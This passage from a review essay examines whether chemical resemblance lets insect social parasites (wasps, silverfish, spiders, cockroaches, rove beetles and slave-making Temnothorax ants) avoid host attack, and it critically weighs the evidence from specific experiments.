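Lorenzi, Azzani and Bagnères found some evidence for such a benefit. They analysed 29 *P. biglumis* foundresses from three Alpine populations with different rates of parasitism. All the foundresses came from unparasitised nests, so a parasite could not have altered their profiles.

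| Population | Colonies parasitised | Hydrocarbon per mg of wasp | Share of branched alkanes | Rain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgenèvre | 23.5% | 318 ng | 56% | 1.4 mm |
| Ferrere | 5.6% | 224 ng | 53% | 2.5 mm |
| Carì | 0% | 220 ng | 52% | 2.7 mm |

Foundresses carried the most hydrocarbon at Montgenèvre, where parasites were most common. The researchers interpret this as an evolved response that strengthens the colony's odour, much as the surplus hypothesis proposes. But Montgenèvre was also the driest site, and wasps there could need more hydrocarbon to retain water. Hydrocarbon amount was associated as strongly with rainfall as with parasites. Wasps at Montgenèvre also had a higher share of branched alkanes, which favours recognition over waterproofing because branching makes the coat more permeable, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Ferrere and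 Carì hardly differed in amount, so the main result depends on a single population.

Even if parasites caused the whole increase, it would not account for the full gap between parasite and host. A parasite with 22 per cent of the Montgenèvre amount would carry about 70 nanograms per milligram, if she weighs about the same as her host. Foundresses at Carì, where there are no parasites, carry roughly three times as much. They may have some surplus too, because females of their own species also try to usurp nests, and colonies everywhere need to recognise these usurpers. But that surplus would have to make up about two-thirds of their hydrocarbon for the parasite's amount to be normal.

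The amounts on old parasites are also evidence against the idea that *P. atrimandibularis* carries only as much hydrocarbon as a wasp of her size needs. At the end of the season, when she has stopped laying eggs, she has nearly three times as much as her hosts. Her low amount in early summer, when she depends on them, is therefore unlikely to be a fixed physiological limit. The late increase might be a symptom of ageing, since she dies soon afterwards. But her daughters, which emerge at about that time and must invade nests the following year, carry only 70 per cent of the hosts' amount.

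## Silverfish, spiders and cockroaches: does resemblance cause acceptance?

Hydrocarbons rub off between animals that touch, so a parasite that ants tolerate for any reason will come to smell like them. The resemblance may therefore be either a cause or a result of its acceptance. von Beeren (2011), in *Social integration of macroparasites in ant societies*, points out that a chemical match alone doesn't show that a parasite deceives its host or benefits from the match. Researchers have to change the match and see whether the hosts behave differently. The glass dummies used with large blues were a test of this kind, but they couldn't show whether the match helps a live parasite survive in a nest.

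### A silverfish that rubs against young ants

The silverfish *Malayatelura ponerophila* steals food in colonies of *Leptogenys distinguenda*, a Southeast Asian army ant. It prefers the centre of the nest, where the callows and brood are, and often rubs its body against the ants. Its hydrocarbons resemble those of the ants. In *Acquisition of chemical recognition cues facilitates integration into ant societies*, von Beeren, Schulz and colleagues (2011) investigated where these compounds come from and whether they protect the silverfish.

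To trace the compounds, the researchers used a 20-carbon linear alkane containing deuterium (heavy hydrogen) to distinguish it from anything the insects produce. They dried a solution of it onto the inside of a glass vial and moved 60 callows gently around in the vial for half an hour. The callows then spent three days in a nest with 100 unlabelled workers, some brood, 21 silverfish and 10 forest woodlice, which do not seek contact with ants.

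By the end, the silverfish carried about as much of the label as the callows, with medians of 45 and 46 nanograms per square millimetre of body surface. The adult workers carried 11 and the woodlice almost none. Woodlice that the researchers labelled directly carried 100, so woodlouse cuticle can hold the label. The silverfish had therefore acquired it through contact with the ants.

The label was a single artificial compound, and the researchers assume that the ants' own hydrocarbons pass to the silverfish in the same way. This is reasonable, since rubbing is unlikely to transfer one alkane and leave the rest. It also fits the loss of hydrocarbons in silverfish kept away from the ants. The median amount fell from 55 nanograms per square millimetre to 11 in silverfish isolated for six days and 14 in those isolated for nine, compared with 106 in worker ants. Five of the 58 silverfish isolated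 for nine days had no detectable hydrocarbons. A silverfish that made its own compounds might also produce less of them when alone, much as *Maculinea* caterpillars change what they make, but that would not explain the transfer of the label.

The researchers then returned silverfish, one at a time, to groups of 200 workers from their own colony and recorded 50 encounters for each. They used workers caught on raids, which are more aggressive than those that stay in the nest. Across four colonies, they tested 53 silverfish that had been isolated and 53 that had not. The table combines the counts in von Beeren's dissertation for three of the colonies and includes only silverfish that completed the test. "Aggressive" means that a worker chased, snapped at or tried to sting the silverfish.

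| Colony | Days isolated | Aggressive encounters, not isolated | Aggressive encounters, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 of 333 (7 silverfish) | 59 of 308 (6 silverfish) |
| B | 6 | 8 of 910 (18 silverfish) | 500 of 1,143 (22 silverfish) |
| C | 9 | 44 of 1,102 (21 silverfish) | 74 of 596 (12 silverfish) |

In the fourth colony, workers seized all eight isolated silverfish before the test ended. In all, workers seized 13 of the 53 isolated silverfish and one of the others, judging by how many left the tests early (the article gives 4 per cent for the others, which would be two). Since eight of the 13 were in the fourth colony, the rate of seizure is less informative than the rise in aggression, which occurred in all four colonies. In colony C, the researchers also extracted the hydrocarbons of the silverfish they had just tested and confirmed that the isolated ones resembled the workers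 less.

Isolation might have weakened the silverfish or contaminated them with odours from their boxes. To check, the researchers isolated another group for six days, then put some of them with 50 callows for 24 hours. These silverfish regained much of their resemblance to the workers and met less aggression than those that went straight into the test (p < 0.001 for both). Adult workers isolated for nine days did not lose hydrocarbon, and their nestmates accepted them; only five of 2,777 interactions were aggressive.

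These controls make lasting injury and contamination unlikely, but the silverfish's behaviour could still have contributed. In all three colonies in the table, isolated silverfish ran from approaching ants more often than the others did (in colony B, in 15 per cent of encounters compared with 4 per cent). Running may provoke a chase, and a day among callows might calm a silverfish as well as restore its odour. The loss of host compounds remains the most likely cause, since the silverfish may have run because the ants were attacking them.

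von Beeren and colleagues could not determine which chemical change mattered. The isolated silverfish had fewer compounds, in different proportions and smaller amounts. If carrying less hydrocarbon were protective in itself, as chemical insignificance requires, workers should have attacked them less. The result is also hard to explain if workers apply only the undesirable-present rule, which is to reject foreign or excessive cues.

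### The spider in the same nests

The spider *Gamasomorpha maschwitzi* also steals food from *L. distinguenda*. It often climbs onto workers and rubs its legs against them, and it follows closely behind an ant when the colony moves. Von Beeren's dissertation describes similar experiments with this spider.

This time the researchers labelled both workers and callows. After three days the ants carried 32 nanograms of the label per square millimetre, silverfish in the same nest 7.5 and the 17 spiders 3.4. The spiders therefore also acquire compounds from the ants, but less effectively than the silverfish do. Nine days of isolation reduced the spiders' hydrocarbons from 4 nanograms per square millimetre to 0.16. Workers carried 112 nanograms per square millimetre, so even a spider fresh from the colony had only about a thirtieth of its hosts' concentration.

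Workers hardly ever attacked the spiders, isolated or not. In tests of ten isolated spiders and 13 others in one colony, median aggression was zero in both groups (p = 0.787). With only ten isolated spiders, the test could have missed a small increase in attacks. Workers did, however, examine isolated spiders with their antennae more often and ignore them less often.

The researchers tested silverfish in the same colony, which allows a direct comparison. They scored each guest's resemblance to the workers on an index from 0 (nothing in common) to 100 (identical).

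| Guest | Median resemblance to workers | Aggression from workers |
|---|---|---|
| Silverfish, not isolated | 18.0 | low |
| Silverfish, isolated | 5.4 | significantly higher than for the other three groups |
| Spider, not isolated | 4.3 | low |
| Spider, isolated | 0.4 | low |

Isolated silverfish and ordinary spiders had about the same weak chemical resemblance to the ant workers, but the workers attacked the silverfish much more. A poor match therefore doesn't always lead to attack. The silverfish seems to depend on the odour it takes from the ants, while the spider can do without most of it.

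The spider experiment does not show that a chemical match is useless. The spiders' odour was already very faint, and isolation removed most of what was left, so the researchers never compared a spider with a strong match to one with a weak match. More frequent inspection might put a spider at risk in a natural nest, where it meets many more workers. Perhaps its faint odour protects it through chemical insignificance, although workers should then have paid less attention to the isolated spiders. Its shape or way of moving may also keep the ants from attacking.

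Some animals need no chemical disguise to avoid attack. In preliminary trials, the ants ignored the woodlice that the researchers later used as controls, and the woodlice took up almost none of the label from the ants. The absence of attacks is therefore weak evidence of deception unless the hosts attack once the supposed disguise is removed.

### Cockroaches among strange ants

*Attaphila* cockroaches, about 3 millimetres long, live in the nests of leaf-cutting ants and seem to eat the fungus the ants grow. They reach new colonies along foraging trails or by clinging to young queens on their mating flights. In *Chemical disguise of myrmecophilous cockroaches and its implications for understanding nestmate recognition*, Nehring, Dani and colleagues (2016) left the cockroaches' odour unaltered and varied the ants they met.

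They collected colonies of two leaf-cutting ants in Panama, *Atta colombica* and *Acromyrmex octospinosus*, each of which had its own undescribed species of cockroach. They put 70 cockroaches one by one into dishes with a few workers and a piece of fungus. The workers came from the cockroach's own colony, another colony of the same species or a colony of the other species. The observer did not know which colony each cockroach came from.

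Workers rarely attacked cockroaches from their own colony. They were more aggressive to cockroaches from other colonies of the same ant species, and most aggressive to those that lived with the other ant species. After 48 hours, 17 of 22 cockroaches kept with their own colony were alive, compared with 9 of 23 kept with another colony of the same species and 10 of 25 kept with the other species. Both kinds of cockroach were tested in all three settings, so differences in size or shape between them can't explain this pattern.

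The cockroaches' profiles fit an explanation based on colony odour. Using the profiles alone, a statistical procedure assigned 34 of 39 ants and cockroaches from *Atta* nests to the correct colony. For *Acromyrmex* nests, it correctly assigned all 15 ants but only 7 of the 12 cockroaches. The evidence for a colony-specific match is much stronger for the *Atta* cockroaches. Nobody knows yet whether either cockroach species makes the compounds or takes them from the ants.

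The familiar dishes also contained fungus from the cockroach's own nest, so the cockroach might have settled sooner and attracted less attention. In the tests, the cockroaches avoided inspection and often hid in crevices with only their smooth, round backs exposed, which made them hard to bite. Leaf-cutting ants also seem to use some volatile compounds in recognition, and the chemical analysis could have missed these.

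The study also examined why, when workers from two colonies meet, one side is often more aggressive than the other. This could happen if workers follow the undesirable-present rule and hardly react to missing cues. Suppose two colonies have the same compounds, except that the second has one extra. Workers from the first should attack workers from the second, which have less reason to attack in return.

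If recognition works this way, a cockroach with a lower concentration of surface compounds should provoke less aggression. *Acromyrmex* workers have a lower concentration than *Atta* workers, and their cockroaches tend to have a lower concentration than *Atta* cockroaches (p = 0.067). Both ants were also less aggressive to the *Acromyrmex* cockroaches. Nehring and colleagues conclude that this fully supports the asymmetric model. That conclusion seems too strong, because they compared only two species of cockroach, which also carry different compounds, and the difference in concentration was not statistically significant. They call the test correlative and recommend experiments that alter the profiles.

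The silverfish seem to contradict the asymmetric model, because they met more aggression when they carried less of the colony odour. But the isolated silverfish had a faded version of the odour of the colony they were tested with, while most of the cockroaches had the odour of a different colony. A weaker odour may help an intruder in a strange colony but harm a guest whose hosts expect it to smell like them.

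### Beetles that look and smell like army ants

von Beeren, Brückner and colleagues (2018), in *Chemical and behavioral integration of army ant-associated rove beetles*, compared two kinds of beetle that live with *Eciton* army ants in Costa Rica. Beetles of the genera *Ecitophya* and *Ecitomorpha* have an ant-like body, live inside the colony and eat the ants' prey. Each of the four species at the site occurred with only one species of ant. Beetles of the genus *Tetradonia* look like ordinary rove beetles, stay mainly at the edge of the colony and prey on the ants. They live with two to six host species.

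The researchers put beetles one at a time among about 100 *Eciton burchellii* workers and watched each for a minute. For comparison, they did the same with workers of a related ant, *E. hamatum*.

| Animal introduced | Number tested | Contacts per minute | Aggressive acts per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist beetles | 46 | 37 | 0 |
| Generalist beetles (*Tetradonia*) | 14 | 3.5 | 0 |
| *E. hamatum* workers | 10 | 23 | 6 |

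The specialists' hydrocarbons closely matched those of the ants and did not differ significantly in composition from those of *E. burchellii* larvae. The generalists' hydrocarbons matched less well and were less concentrated, but included no compounds that the ants lacked. The workers attacked neither kind of beetle in these tests, despite the difference in resemblance.

The generalists hid in crevices and made only about 50 contacts in total, so their result is weak evidence that the ants accept them. In the field and in other laboratory observations, the researchers occasionally saw ants attack *Tetradonia* but never the specialists, which would make sense if a close match protects a beetle. But the specialists also seek out and groom ants, which should transfer hydrocarbons, so their close match could partly result from being accepted. The generalists might pick up their weaker resemblance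 while catching and eating ants.

von Beeren and colleagues consider it likely that workers mistake the specialists for nestmates. They nevertheless say that the resemblance should count as mimicry only if there is evidence that it deceives the ants, and they recommend altering the beetles' profiles as in the silverfish experiment.

### A caterpillar's odour on paper

Transferring an animal's compounds to an object removes the effects of the animal's shape and behaviour. In *Ant responses in a lycaenid–ant symbiosis are not facilitated by cuticular compounds alone*, Zemeitat, Coquilleau and colleagues (2025) did this with the Australian imperial blue butterfly, *Jalmenus evagoras*, and compared the results with how ants treat live caterpillars. The butterfly is a mutualist, not a parasite. *Iridomyrmex mayri* ants guard its caterpillars, which feed them sugars and amino acids. But the caterpillars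 face a recognition problem similar to a parasite's, since a female may lay her eggs near a different colony from the one that tended her as a caterpillar.

The researchers used hexane to wash compounds from ants or fully grown caterpillars, soaked small strips of filter paper in the extracts and let the solvent evaporate. They then put each strip in a dish with eight workers and filmed the workers for eight minutes. The extracts came from ants of the workers' own colony, ants of another colony, caterpillars from the workers' own tree, or caterpillars that another colony had tended on a different tree. Control strips received only solvent. The researchers tested each treatment twice in each of ten colonies.

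Workers made about three times as many long inspections of strips with extract as of control strips. They bit strips with an unfamiliar odour more often than strips with a familiar one, whether the extract came from ants or caterpillars (p < 0.0001). This suggests that the caterpillars had acquired some of the odour of the ants that tended them. Workers dragged strips with the odour of familiar caterpillars more often than any others. In nature they drag or carry young caterpillars when someone tries to remove them, so the dragging was probably protective. Workers could therefore distinguish caterpillars from ants, and familiar odours from unfamiliar ones, by the extracts alone.

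In the second experiment, workers met live caterpillars in the second or fourth of their five growth stages, from the same tree or another tree. In 52 trials, the workers inspected and bit the older caterpillars more often. Familiarity made no difference to inspection and a barely significant difference to biting (p = 0.049), which follow-up comparisons between the groups did not support. With live caterpillars, the strong reaction to unfamiliar odour on paper had almost disappeared.

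Zemeitat and colleagues suggest that a live caterpillar provides other signals that outweigh its colony odour. Older caterpillars, for example, vibrate and supply substantial amounts of food. The youngest do little of either, so workers may recognise a general caterpillar odour, or may be unable to tell familiar young caterpillars from unfamiliar ones.

The two experiments also used caterpillars of different ages. The extracts came from fifth-stage caterpillars, because small ones would have yielded too little material, while the live caterpillars were in the second and fourth stages. The researchers argue that the fourth and fifth stages are very similar in form and in how many ants tend them, but they did not compare the hydrocarbons of the two stages. The dose may have differed too, since each extract came from three caterpillars. Biting may also mean different things in the two experiments.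 Workers bit older live caterpillars much more than young ones, even though they tend the older ones most heavily.

The experiment shows that a response to an extract may not carry over to a live animal. This limits the evidence on parasites from tests with dummies, filter paper and other objects. Such tests can show what an odour does alone, but not how much it contributes when a host can also feel an intruder move.

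### Size, shape and movement

von Beeren, Brückner and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple phenotypic traits as triggers of host attacks towards ant symbionts*, measured the effects of several traits at once. They tested 314 guests belonging to 29 species with colonies of six *Eciton* species, watching most of them for three minutes, and recorded each guest's weight, body shape and chemical resemblance to its hosts. About 5 per cent of some 18,000 contacts were aggressive.

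Chemical resemblance had no clear overall effect on aggression (p = 0.958), whereas weight and body shape did. Workers attacked only 5 of the 55 guests with a dry weight below 0.3 milligrams, but 40 of the 51 with a dry weight above 3 milligrams. Adults of the rove beetle *Vatesus*, for example, scored a median of 93 out of 100 for resemblance, yet workers attacked them an average of 14 times in three minutes. Workers hardly ever attacked the larvae, which scored 36.

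The lack of an overall effect in the army ant study does not contradict the silverfish experiment, which compared members of a single species, all with the same body shape. A silverfish can be worse off when it loses its chemical resemblance to the ants, even if resemblance poorly predicts which guest species ants attack. The effect of resemblance in the army ant study also varied with body shape, so resemblance may matter in some groups.

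The effects of size and shape are hard to separate from those of other traits. Most of the body shapes occurred only in closely related species, which may also share glands, habits or ways of moving that affect the ants. Very small guests also tend to carry very little hydrocarbon. The researchers detected none on 26 of the phorid flies they analysed, so ants may overlook these flies because they are small, because they have little odour, or both. Sound may also influence how ants respond, as Casacci and colleagues found with a parasitic ant queen.

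Similarity across the whole profile may also be the wrong measure. *Chemical and behavioural strategies along the spectrum of host specificity* describes other ant-associated silverfish that moderately to strongly resembled their hosts. The ants eventually detected all of them and treated them with some aggression. The paper notes that the match in the recognition cues might be closer than the overall match. In other guests, such as the adult *Vatesus* that workers attacked, the match in those cues could equally be worse.

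An experiment with *Malayatelura ponerophila* could separate odour from the other effects of living with ants. Researchers could isolate silverfish for six days, then use the vial method to coat some with hydrocarbons from their own colony and others with those from a strange colony, and put a third group in a clean vial. If workers accepted only the first group, contact with callows could not be the reason, because none of the silverfish would have had any. Video could show whether the silverfish ran before or after the ants attacked. The same treatment would give the spider *Gamasomorpha maschwitzi* a much stronger odour than it normally carries, and show whether ants still tolerate it when it smells of another colony.

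## Slave-makers of acorn ants: a shared shift in profile, and how hosts respond

Comparing species can also show whether an odour serves as a disguise. If several ant species became parasites independently and their odour profiles then changed in the same direction, something about parasitic life probably caused the change. Slave-making *Temnothorax* ants allow this comparison because their hosts, the acorn ants, belong to the same genus and live in the same woods.

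### Small colonies and few raiders

Acorn ants are a few millimetres long, and a whole colony fits inside a hollow acorn or twig. Czechowski and Godzińska (2014), in *Enslaved ants*, put the number of slave-making species at a little over 60, or about 0.5 per cent of all ant species. Three of them raid acorn ants in North America: *T. americanus* (*Protomognathus americanus* in older papers), *T. duloticus* and *T. pilagens* (named only in 2014). Their hosts are *T. longispinosus*, *T. curvispinosus* and *T. ambiguus*.

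A host nest contains about 50 workers on average, and a slave-maker nest only about five slave-maker workers, according to *Species-specific genes under selection characterize the co-evolution of slavemaker and host lifestyles*. Slaves do the foraging and brood care, and the slave-makers are active only in the summer raiding season. Even if all five join a raid, they face perhaps ten times as many defenders, so a small delay in the hosts' response could decide the outcome.

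The three species raid in different ways (Kleeberg 2016, *The importance of recognition and aggression*). *T. americanus* workers never sting but release a gland secretion that diverts the hosts' aggression. *T. duloticus* workers sting many defenders to death. *T. pilagens* workers often enter without a fight and carry off adult ants as well as brood.

A young slave-maker queen takes over a host nest much as an Amazon ant queen does. But in many species she drives away or kills all the adult workers as well as the resident queen, according to *Comparative analyses of caste, sex, and developmental stage-specific transcriptomes in two Temnothorax ants*. The workers that later emerge from the captured brood raise her offspring. Unlike an Amazon ant queen, which needs adult workers to adopt her, she can rely on workers that have not yet learned any colony's odour.

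### Fewer branched compounds, more linear ones

Kleeberg and her co-workers Florian Menzel and Susanne Foitzik compared the three slave-makers with the three hosts. They collected colonies in New York, Ohio, West Virginia and Michigan in 2013 and took them to a laboratory in Germany. There they froze most of the new ants three to five days after they emerged, so that differences in age, food and temperature would not obscure differences between species. They analysed 372 ants from intact colonies and 246 that had emerged away from older ants.

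Slave-maker workers had shorter-chain hydrocarbons than host workers. Their profiles contained a larger share of linear alkanes and a smaller share of alkanes with one or two methyl branches. They also contained a smaller share of nine compounds that an earlier analysis by Jongepier and Foitzik had linked to nestmate recognition in *T. longispinosus*. The total amount of hydrocarbon did not differ significantly between slave-makers and hosts (p = 0.887).

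Because the total stays the same, a larger share of linear alkanes means less of the branched ones. Kleeberg suggests that linear alkanes dilute the recognition cues in this way. Slave-makers would then be chemically insignificant only in the broad sense, not under the original definition, which requires a nearly odourless insect. *Genomic Signatures of Selection Across Climate Gradients* uses the term for *T. americanus*.

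The shorter chains are harder to explain as concealment. Insects find long-chain hydrocarbons harder to perceive, so a parasite hiding its odour should have longer chains, if anything. Kleeberg's explanation is that long linear alkanes pack tightly and would make the wax too stiff, so an ant with many linear alkanes may need shorter ones to keep the wax fluid. The shorter chains would then be a side effect of the change in compounds and would not help deceive hosts.

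The effect of slave-making was strongest in workers. In Kleeberg's thesis, male and virgin queen slave-makers also had more linear alkanes than those of the hosts, but they did not have less of the nine putative cues. The published version of the study, *The influence of slavemaking lifestyle, caste and sex on chemical profiles in Temnothorax ants* (2016), concludes that slave-making had little effect on the chemical profiles of virgin queens.

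Deception doesn't easily explain this, since a queen must enter a host nest and Kleeberg had expected her to show chemical adaptations. A queen that drives out the adult workers may need less disguise. She might also change her profile after mating, which the study could not have detected because all its queens were virgins a few days old. Males never meet hosts on raids, so deception can't directly explain their extra linear alkanes. Kleeberg thinks males inherit the trait because selection on their sisters is strong. This is plausible, since males and females share most of the genes for making hydrocarbons.

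Some ants were isolated to test whether slave-makers get their profile from their slaves. According to the published version, isolated ants showed the same shifts as ants from intact colonies. The statistics in the thesis support this only partly. Among isolated workers, slave-makers still had a larger share of linear alkanes than hosts (p < 0.001) and a smaller share of alkanes with two branches (p = 0.026). But they no longer differed significantly from hosts in the nine putative cues (p = 0.46), and the difference in chain length reversed.

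Most of that change occurred in the hosts. Host workers that emerged alone had a smaller share of the putative cues than those that emerged among nestmates, while slave-maker workers had about the same share in both settings. Young host workers may therefore need contact with their colony to build up these cues. Isolation is also stressful, particularly for slave-makers, which can't feed themselves. Only a third of their isolated pupae produced ants that survived until sampling, and two of those ants were *T. pilagens* workers. The larger share of linear alkanes is thus the best-supported part of the result and the most likely to be inherited.

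### Three origins of slave-making

Slave-making evolved several times within this group of ants, so the three species did not inherit their shared chemistry from a slave-making ancestor. The linear alkanes of a single species might have been an accident of its own history. Coincidence is less likely across three independent lineages, but still possible. If each lineage had been equally likely to gain or lose linear alkanes, all three would have gained them by chance one time in eight.

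Other parasites add some support. Kleeberg cites high proportions of linear alkanes in the queens of parasitic leaf-cutting ants and in the eggs of the parasitic hornet *Vespa dybowskii*. The pattern of shorter chains doesn't generalise as well, since one leaf-cutting ant that has only begun to evolve parasitism is richer in long-chain hydrocarbons.

Even firm evidence of convergence would show only that something in the slave-makers' way of life favours linear alkanes. These alkanes may help them escape recognition, but slave-makers also depend on others for food and spend most of the year inactive in the nest, and either habit might affect the chemicals on their cuticle. Waterproofing is an unlikely reason, because ants that stay inside the nest need less protection from drying out than foragers do.

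Kleeberg measured the aggression of *T. longispinosus* and *T. ambiguus* colonies from Michigan, where *T. pilagens* is the local slave-maker. The colonies were more aggressive to *T. americanus* from Ohio than to strangers of their own species (p = 0.020). They were less aggressive to *T. pilagens* than to either of the other slave-makers (p ≤ 0.003), and treated it much as they treated strangers of their own species. Hosts in New York and Ohio, by contrast, attacked their local slave-makers more than they attacked strangers of their own species.

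All three slave-makers have the shift towards linear alkanes, but only *T. pilagens* seems to escape recognition as a special enemy, so the shift can't be enough by itself. Hosts might still attack *T. americanus* and *T. duloticus* even more without it, but comparing profiles can't show this. A behavioural test would need slave-makers of the same species with different amounts of branched alkanes. If hosts attacked those with added branched alkanes more than those with added linear alkanes, the scarcity of branched compounds would be protecting the slave-makers.

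Such a test should use ants old enough to raid. The chemical comparison used ants that had emerged less than a week earlier, and older slave-makers may have acquired more of their slaves' odour. This could reconcile the chemical results for *T. pilagens* with Kleeberg's view that the species disguises itself with host compounds.

### How much resemblance comes from common ancestry

Social parasites in ants, wasps and bees are often close relatives of their hosts, a pattern known as the loose form of Emery's rule. In the strict form, the host is the parasite's closest living relative. *Social parasitism and the molecular basis of phenotypic evolution* points out that such parasites and hosts share recent ancestry and therefore many traits. These traits may include their hydrocarbons, in which case a parasite can resemble its host without having evolved to deceive it.

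Lenoir and colleagues proposed that chemical similarity through shared descent might make parasitism easier to evolve. A parasite that already makes the right kinds of compounds only has to adjust their amounts or take up a little of the colony's blend. The acorn ants fit the first part of this proposal well, because workers of all six species had the same 36 hydrocarbons in the analysis. A slave-maker therefore carries no compound that is wholly foreign to its hosts. The simplest explanation is that the species inherited this set from a common ancestor.

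Kleeberg compared each slave-maker with hosts from the same place and from elsewhere to look for resemblance beyond this shared set. A slave-maker that had evolved to mimic its host should resemble the species it mainly raids, especially the local population. The table gives average similarities from the thesis on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Slave-maker and origin | Main host there | Similarity to main host | Similarity to another host species at the same site |
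|---|---|---|---|
| *T. americanus*, New York | *T. longispinosus* | 52 | 40 (*T. ambiguus*) |
| *T. americanus*, West Virginia | *T. longispinosus* | 60 | 53 (*T. curvispinosus*) |
| *T. duloticus*, Ohio | *T. curvispinosus* | 54 | 54 (*T. longispinosus*) |
| *T. pilagens*, Michigan | *T. ambiguus* | 46 | 53 (*T. longispinosus*) |

Kleeberg concludes that none of the three slave-makers mimics its hosts, although the first two rows alone suggest weak mimicry by *T. americanus*. Resemblance to *T. longispinosus* does not follow the choice of host. *T. duloticus* and *T. pilagens* were at least as similar to it as *T. americanus* was, although each mainly raids another species. New York *T. americanus* were also about as similar to *T. longispinosus* from Michigan (54) as to those from New York. *T. longispinosus* may simply have kept a profile closer to that of the group's common ancestor.

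Slave-makers and their hosts are closely related and start out similar, so resemblance between them needs less explanation than it does in a butterfly caterpillar that smells like an ant. The evidence of adaptation is instead in how the slave-maker has come to differ from its host, which in these ants is the shift towards linear alkanes.

A slave-maker can be closely related to its hosts and still differ from them chemically. *Polyergus breviceps* and its *Formica* hosts belong to related genera, but most of the slave-maker's compounds are absent or nearly absent in the hosts. Emery's rule may also hold for reasons unrelated to hydrocarbons. A slave-maker's larvae depend on host workers for food and care, and the workers are more likely to provide what the larvae need if the two species have similar larvae and diets.

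### Fighting or leaving

Grüter, Jongepier and Foitzik (2018), in *Insect societies fight back*, compare social parasites with bacteria, which must complete a series of steps to infect a body. A slave-maker has to find a host nest, get in and leave with brood, and the ants it captures must then raise its young. A host colony can limit the damage by interfering at any of these steps.

Greater variety in the odours of host colonies may be one defence, since a parasite that matches one colony will then match its neighbours less well. Jongepier and Foitzik found more varied profiles in *T. longispinosus* populations with slave-makers than in those without. Kleeberg compared whole species and did not find more variety among host workers than among slave-maker workers.

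Kleeberg and co-workers found that host colonies that had recently met a single *T. americanus* worker saved more of their brood in a later raid, but only if they were aggressive to begin with. Colonies with more workers were more aggressive, as were those with a queen.

If fighting saves brood, colonies in places with many slave-makers should evolve to be more aggressive. Kleeberg's group found this pattern in two host species when they measured aggression towards ants of their own species from other colonies. The pattern is less likely to be a local accident because both hosts show it.

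Aggression towards the slave-makers themselves showed the opposite pattern. Where *T. americanus* was more common, host colonies attacked it less and more readily evacuated the nest with their brood. Kleeberg interprets this as a switch from fighting to fleeing. Fleeing may be better when a fight is likely to fail, particularly for ants that can move into another acorn.

The slave-makers may also be common in those places because they can suppress the hosts' attacks, in which case weak resistance would be a cause of their abundance and not a response to it. Colonies from populations that attacked *T. americanus* less were more susceptible to its secretion, and the raiders were more likely to survive there. The secretion also causes panic and prevents the hosts from evacuating in an organised way.

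Climate makes the geographical pattern harder to interpret. *Genomic Signatures of Selection Across Climate Gradients* describes slave-makers as more abundant in the warmer south-west of their range, where hosts are less aggressive towards them. In colder regions, short seasons and scarce resources might favour aggression even without parasites. To separate the effects of climate and parasites, researchers would need warm sites with few slave-makers and cold sites with many.

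Neither fighting nor evacuation seems to work well against *T. pilagens*. In Kleeberg's staged raids, more aggressive colonies did not save significantly more of their brood than less aggressive ones (p = 0.630). When hosts did recognise the raiders, most host workers died. Colonies also did not seem to evacuate, although the same kinds of host do so when *T. americanus* attacks. The raiders' quiet entry may leave hosts too little time to evacuate, or may fail to trigger the alarm that starts an evacuation.

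### Slaves that kill the slave-makers' brood

Biologists long assumed that captured workers were of no further use to their own kind. Czechowski and Godzińska cite Gladstone's argument that resistance by slaves could not evolve, because slaves can neither free themselves nor reproduce. Slaves often seem entirely integrated. In colonies of *T. duloticus* and *T. americanus*, they have even joined raids on their own species and helped carry brood home.

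Achenbach and Foitzik found a different response to the slave-makers' young. In laboratory colonies of *T. americanus*, slaves of all three host species eliminated up to two-thirds of the female brood. They killed worker and queen pupae or abandoned them outside the nest. Czechowski and Godzińska stress that these were mature colonies, whose slaves had come from raids.

Alloway and Del Rio Pesado earlier observed something similar in a newly founded *T. americanus* colony. The *T. longispinosus* workers cared for the parasite's brood until the end of the pupal stage, then killed every slave-maker worker that emerged. These hosts were survivors of the colony the parasite queen had taken over. If some were already adults when she arrived, they would have learned their colony's odour before any slave-makers were in the nest, which would make their behaviour easier to explain than that of captured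 slaves.

Slaves taken in raids emerge as adults in the slave-makers' nest and should learn to accept the odours there, so it is unclear how they identify the slave-makers' pupae. Achenbach and co-workers looked for the answer in differences between the hydrocarbons of slave-maker and host pupae. Slaves also greatly outnumber slave-makers in most nests, so the odour they learn may be mainly that of their own species. A pupa that smells different could then seem foreign even to an ant that has lived with slave-makers all its adult life.

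Alloway and Del Rio Pesado saw some slaves bite *T. americanus* workers and drag them out of the nest, while other slaves fed and groomed the same workers. The slaves therefore do not revolt as a group, even though biologists call the killing of brood "slave rebellion".

Hosts can fail to detect slave-makers during a raid but detect their pupae later. Raiders stay only briefly, and they can sting the defenders or make them panic. The pupae lie still for weeks while nurses handle them, and they can't fight or release the raiders' secretion. After many inspections, the nurses may notice even a small chemical difference.

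Enslaved workers can reduce future raids by killing slave-maker brood, though this can't restore what their home colony lost in the raid. An average nest has only about five slave-maker workers, so losing a few replacements could substantially weaken the next raiding party. Achenbach and Foitzik therefore regard the behaviour as a second line of defence that protects nearby host colonies.

Selection can favour killing brood if the colonies that escape raids as a result contain relatives of the slaves. This is possible when slave-makers raid close to home and related colonies nest near one another. If all host colonies in the area benefited equally, however, the behaviour would not spread, because colonies whose captured workers killed no brood would gain just as much. The benefit to relatives answers Gladstone's objection, since a worker that has no offspring can still pass on its genes through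 them. A slave also loses little fitness by resisting, because it has few other ways to increase the number of its relatives.

Slaves may sometimes also reproduce directly. Czechowski and Godzińska report that enslaved *T. curvispinosus* workers laid eggs on the egg pile of a *T. duloticus* queen, although such observations come from the laboratory. In colonies of another slave-maker, *Harpagoxenus sublaevis*, the slave-makers or other slaves usually destroyed the slaves' eggs. Direct reproduction is therefore unlikely to explain why slaves kill their captors' brood.

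Laboratory conditions might also increase the killing, for instance if disturbed or poorly fed workers discard more brood. To measure the slaves' contribution to these deaths, researchers need to know how many slave-maker pupae die when no slaves attack them, and how many host pupae die in the same nests. Field data on the relatedness of neighbouring colonies would then show whether the deaths could benefit the slaves' kin.

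The later defence matters most when earlier ones often fail. If hosts repelled every raid, there would be no slaves, and selection could not act on how slaves treat the slave-makers' brood. Kleeberg notes that an effective first defence can relax selection on further ones. By that reasoning, a slave-maker that becomes better at entering nests also exposes more of its brood to enslaved workers that may kill the brood.

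## Parasites that are noticed and still get in

*Temnothorax americanus* raiders release a secretion that makes host workers panic, so their success does not depend on going unnoticed. Other social parasites also use chemicals that hosts detect, some of which turn workers against each other or their own queen, while others repel workers. A colony may also leave a parasite alone because fighting it would harm the colony more than tolerating it.

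### Workers that kill their own queen

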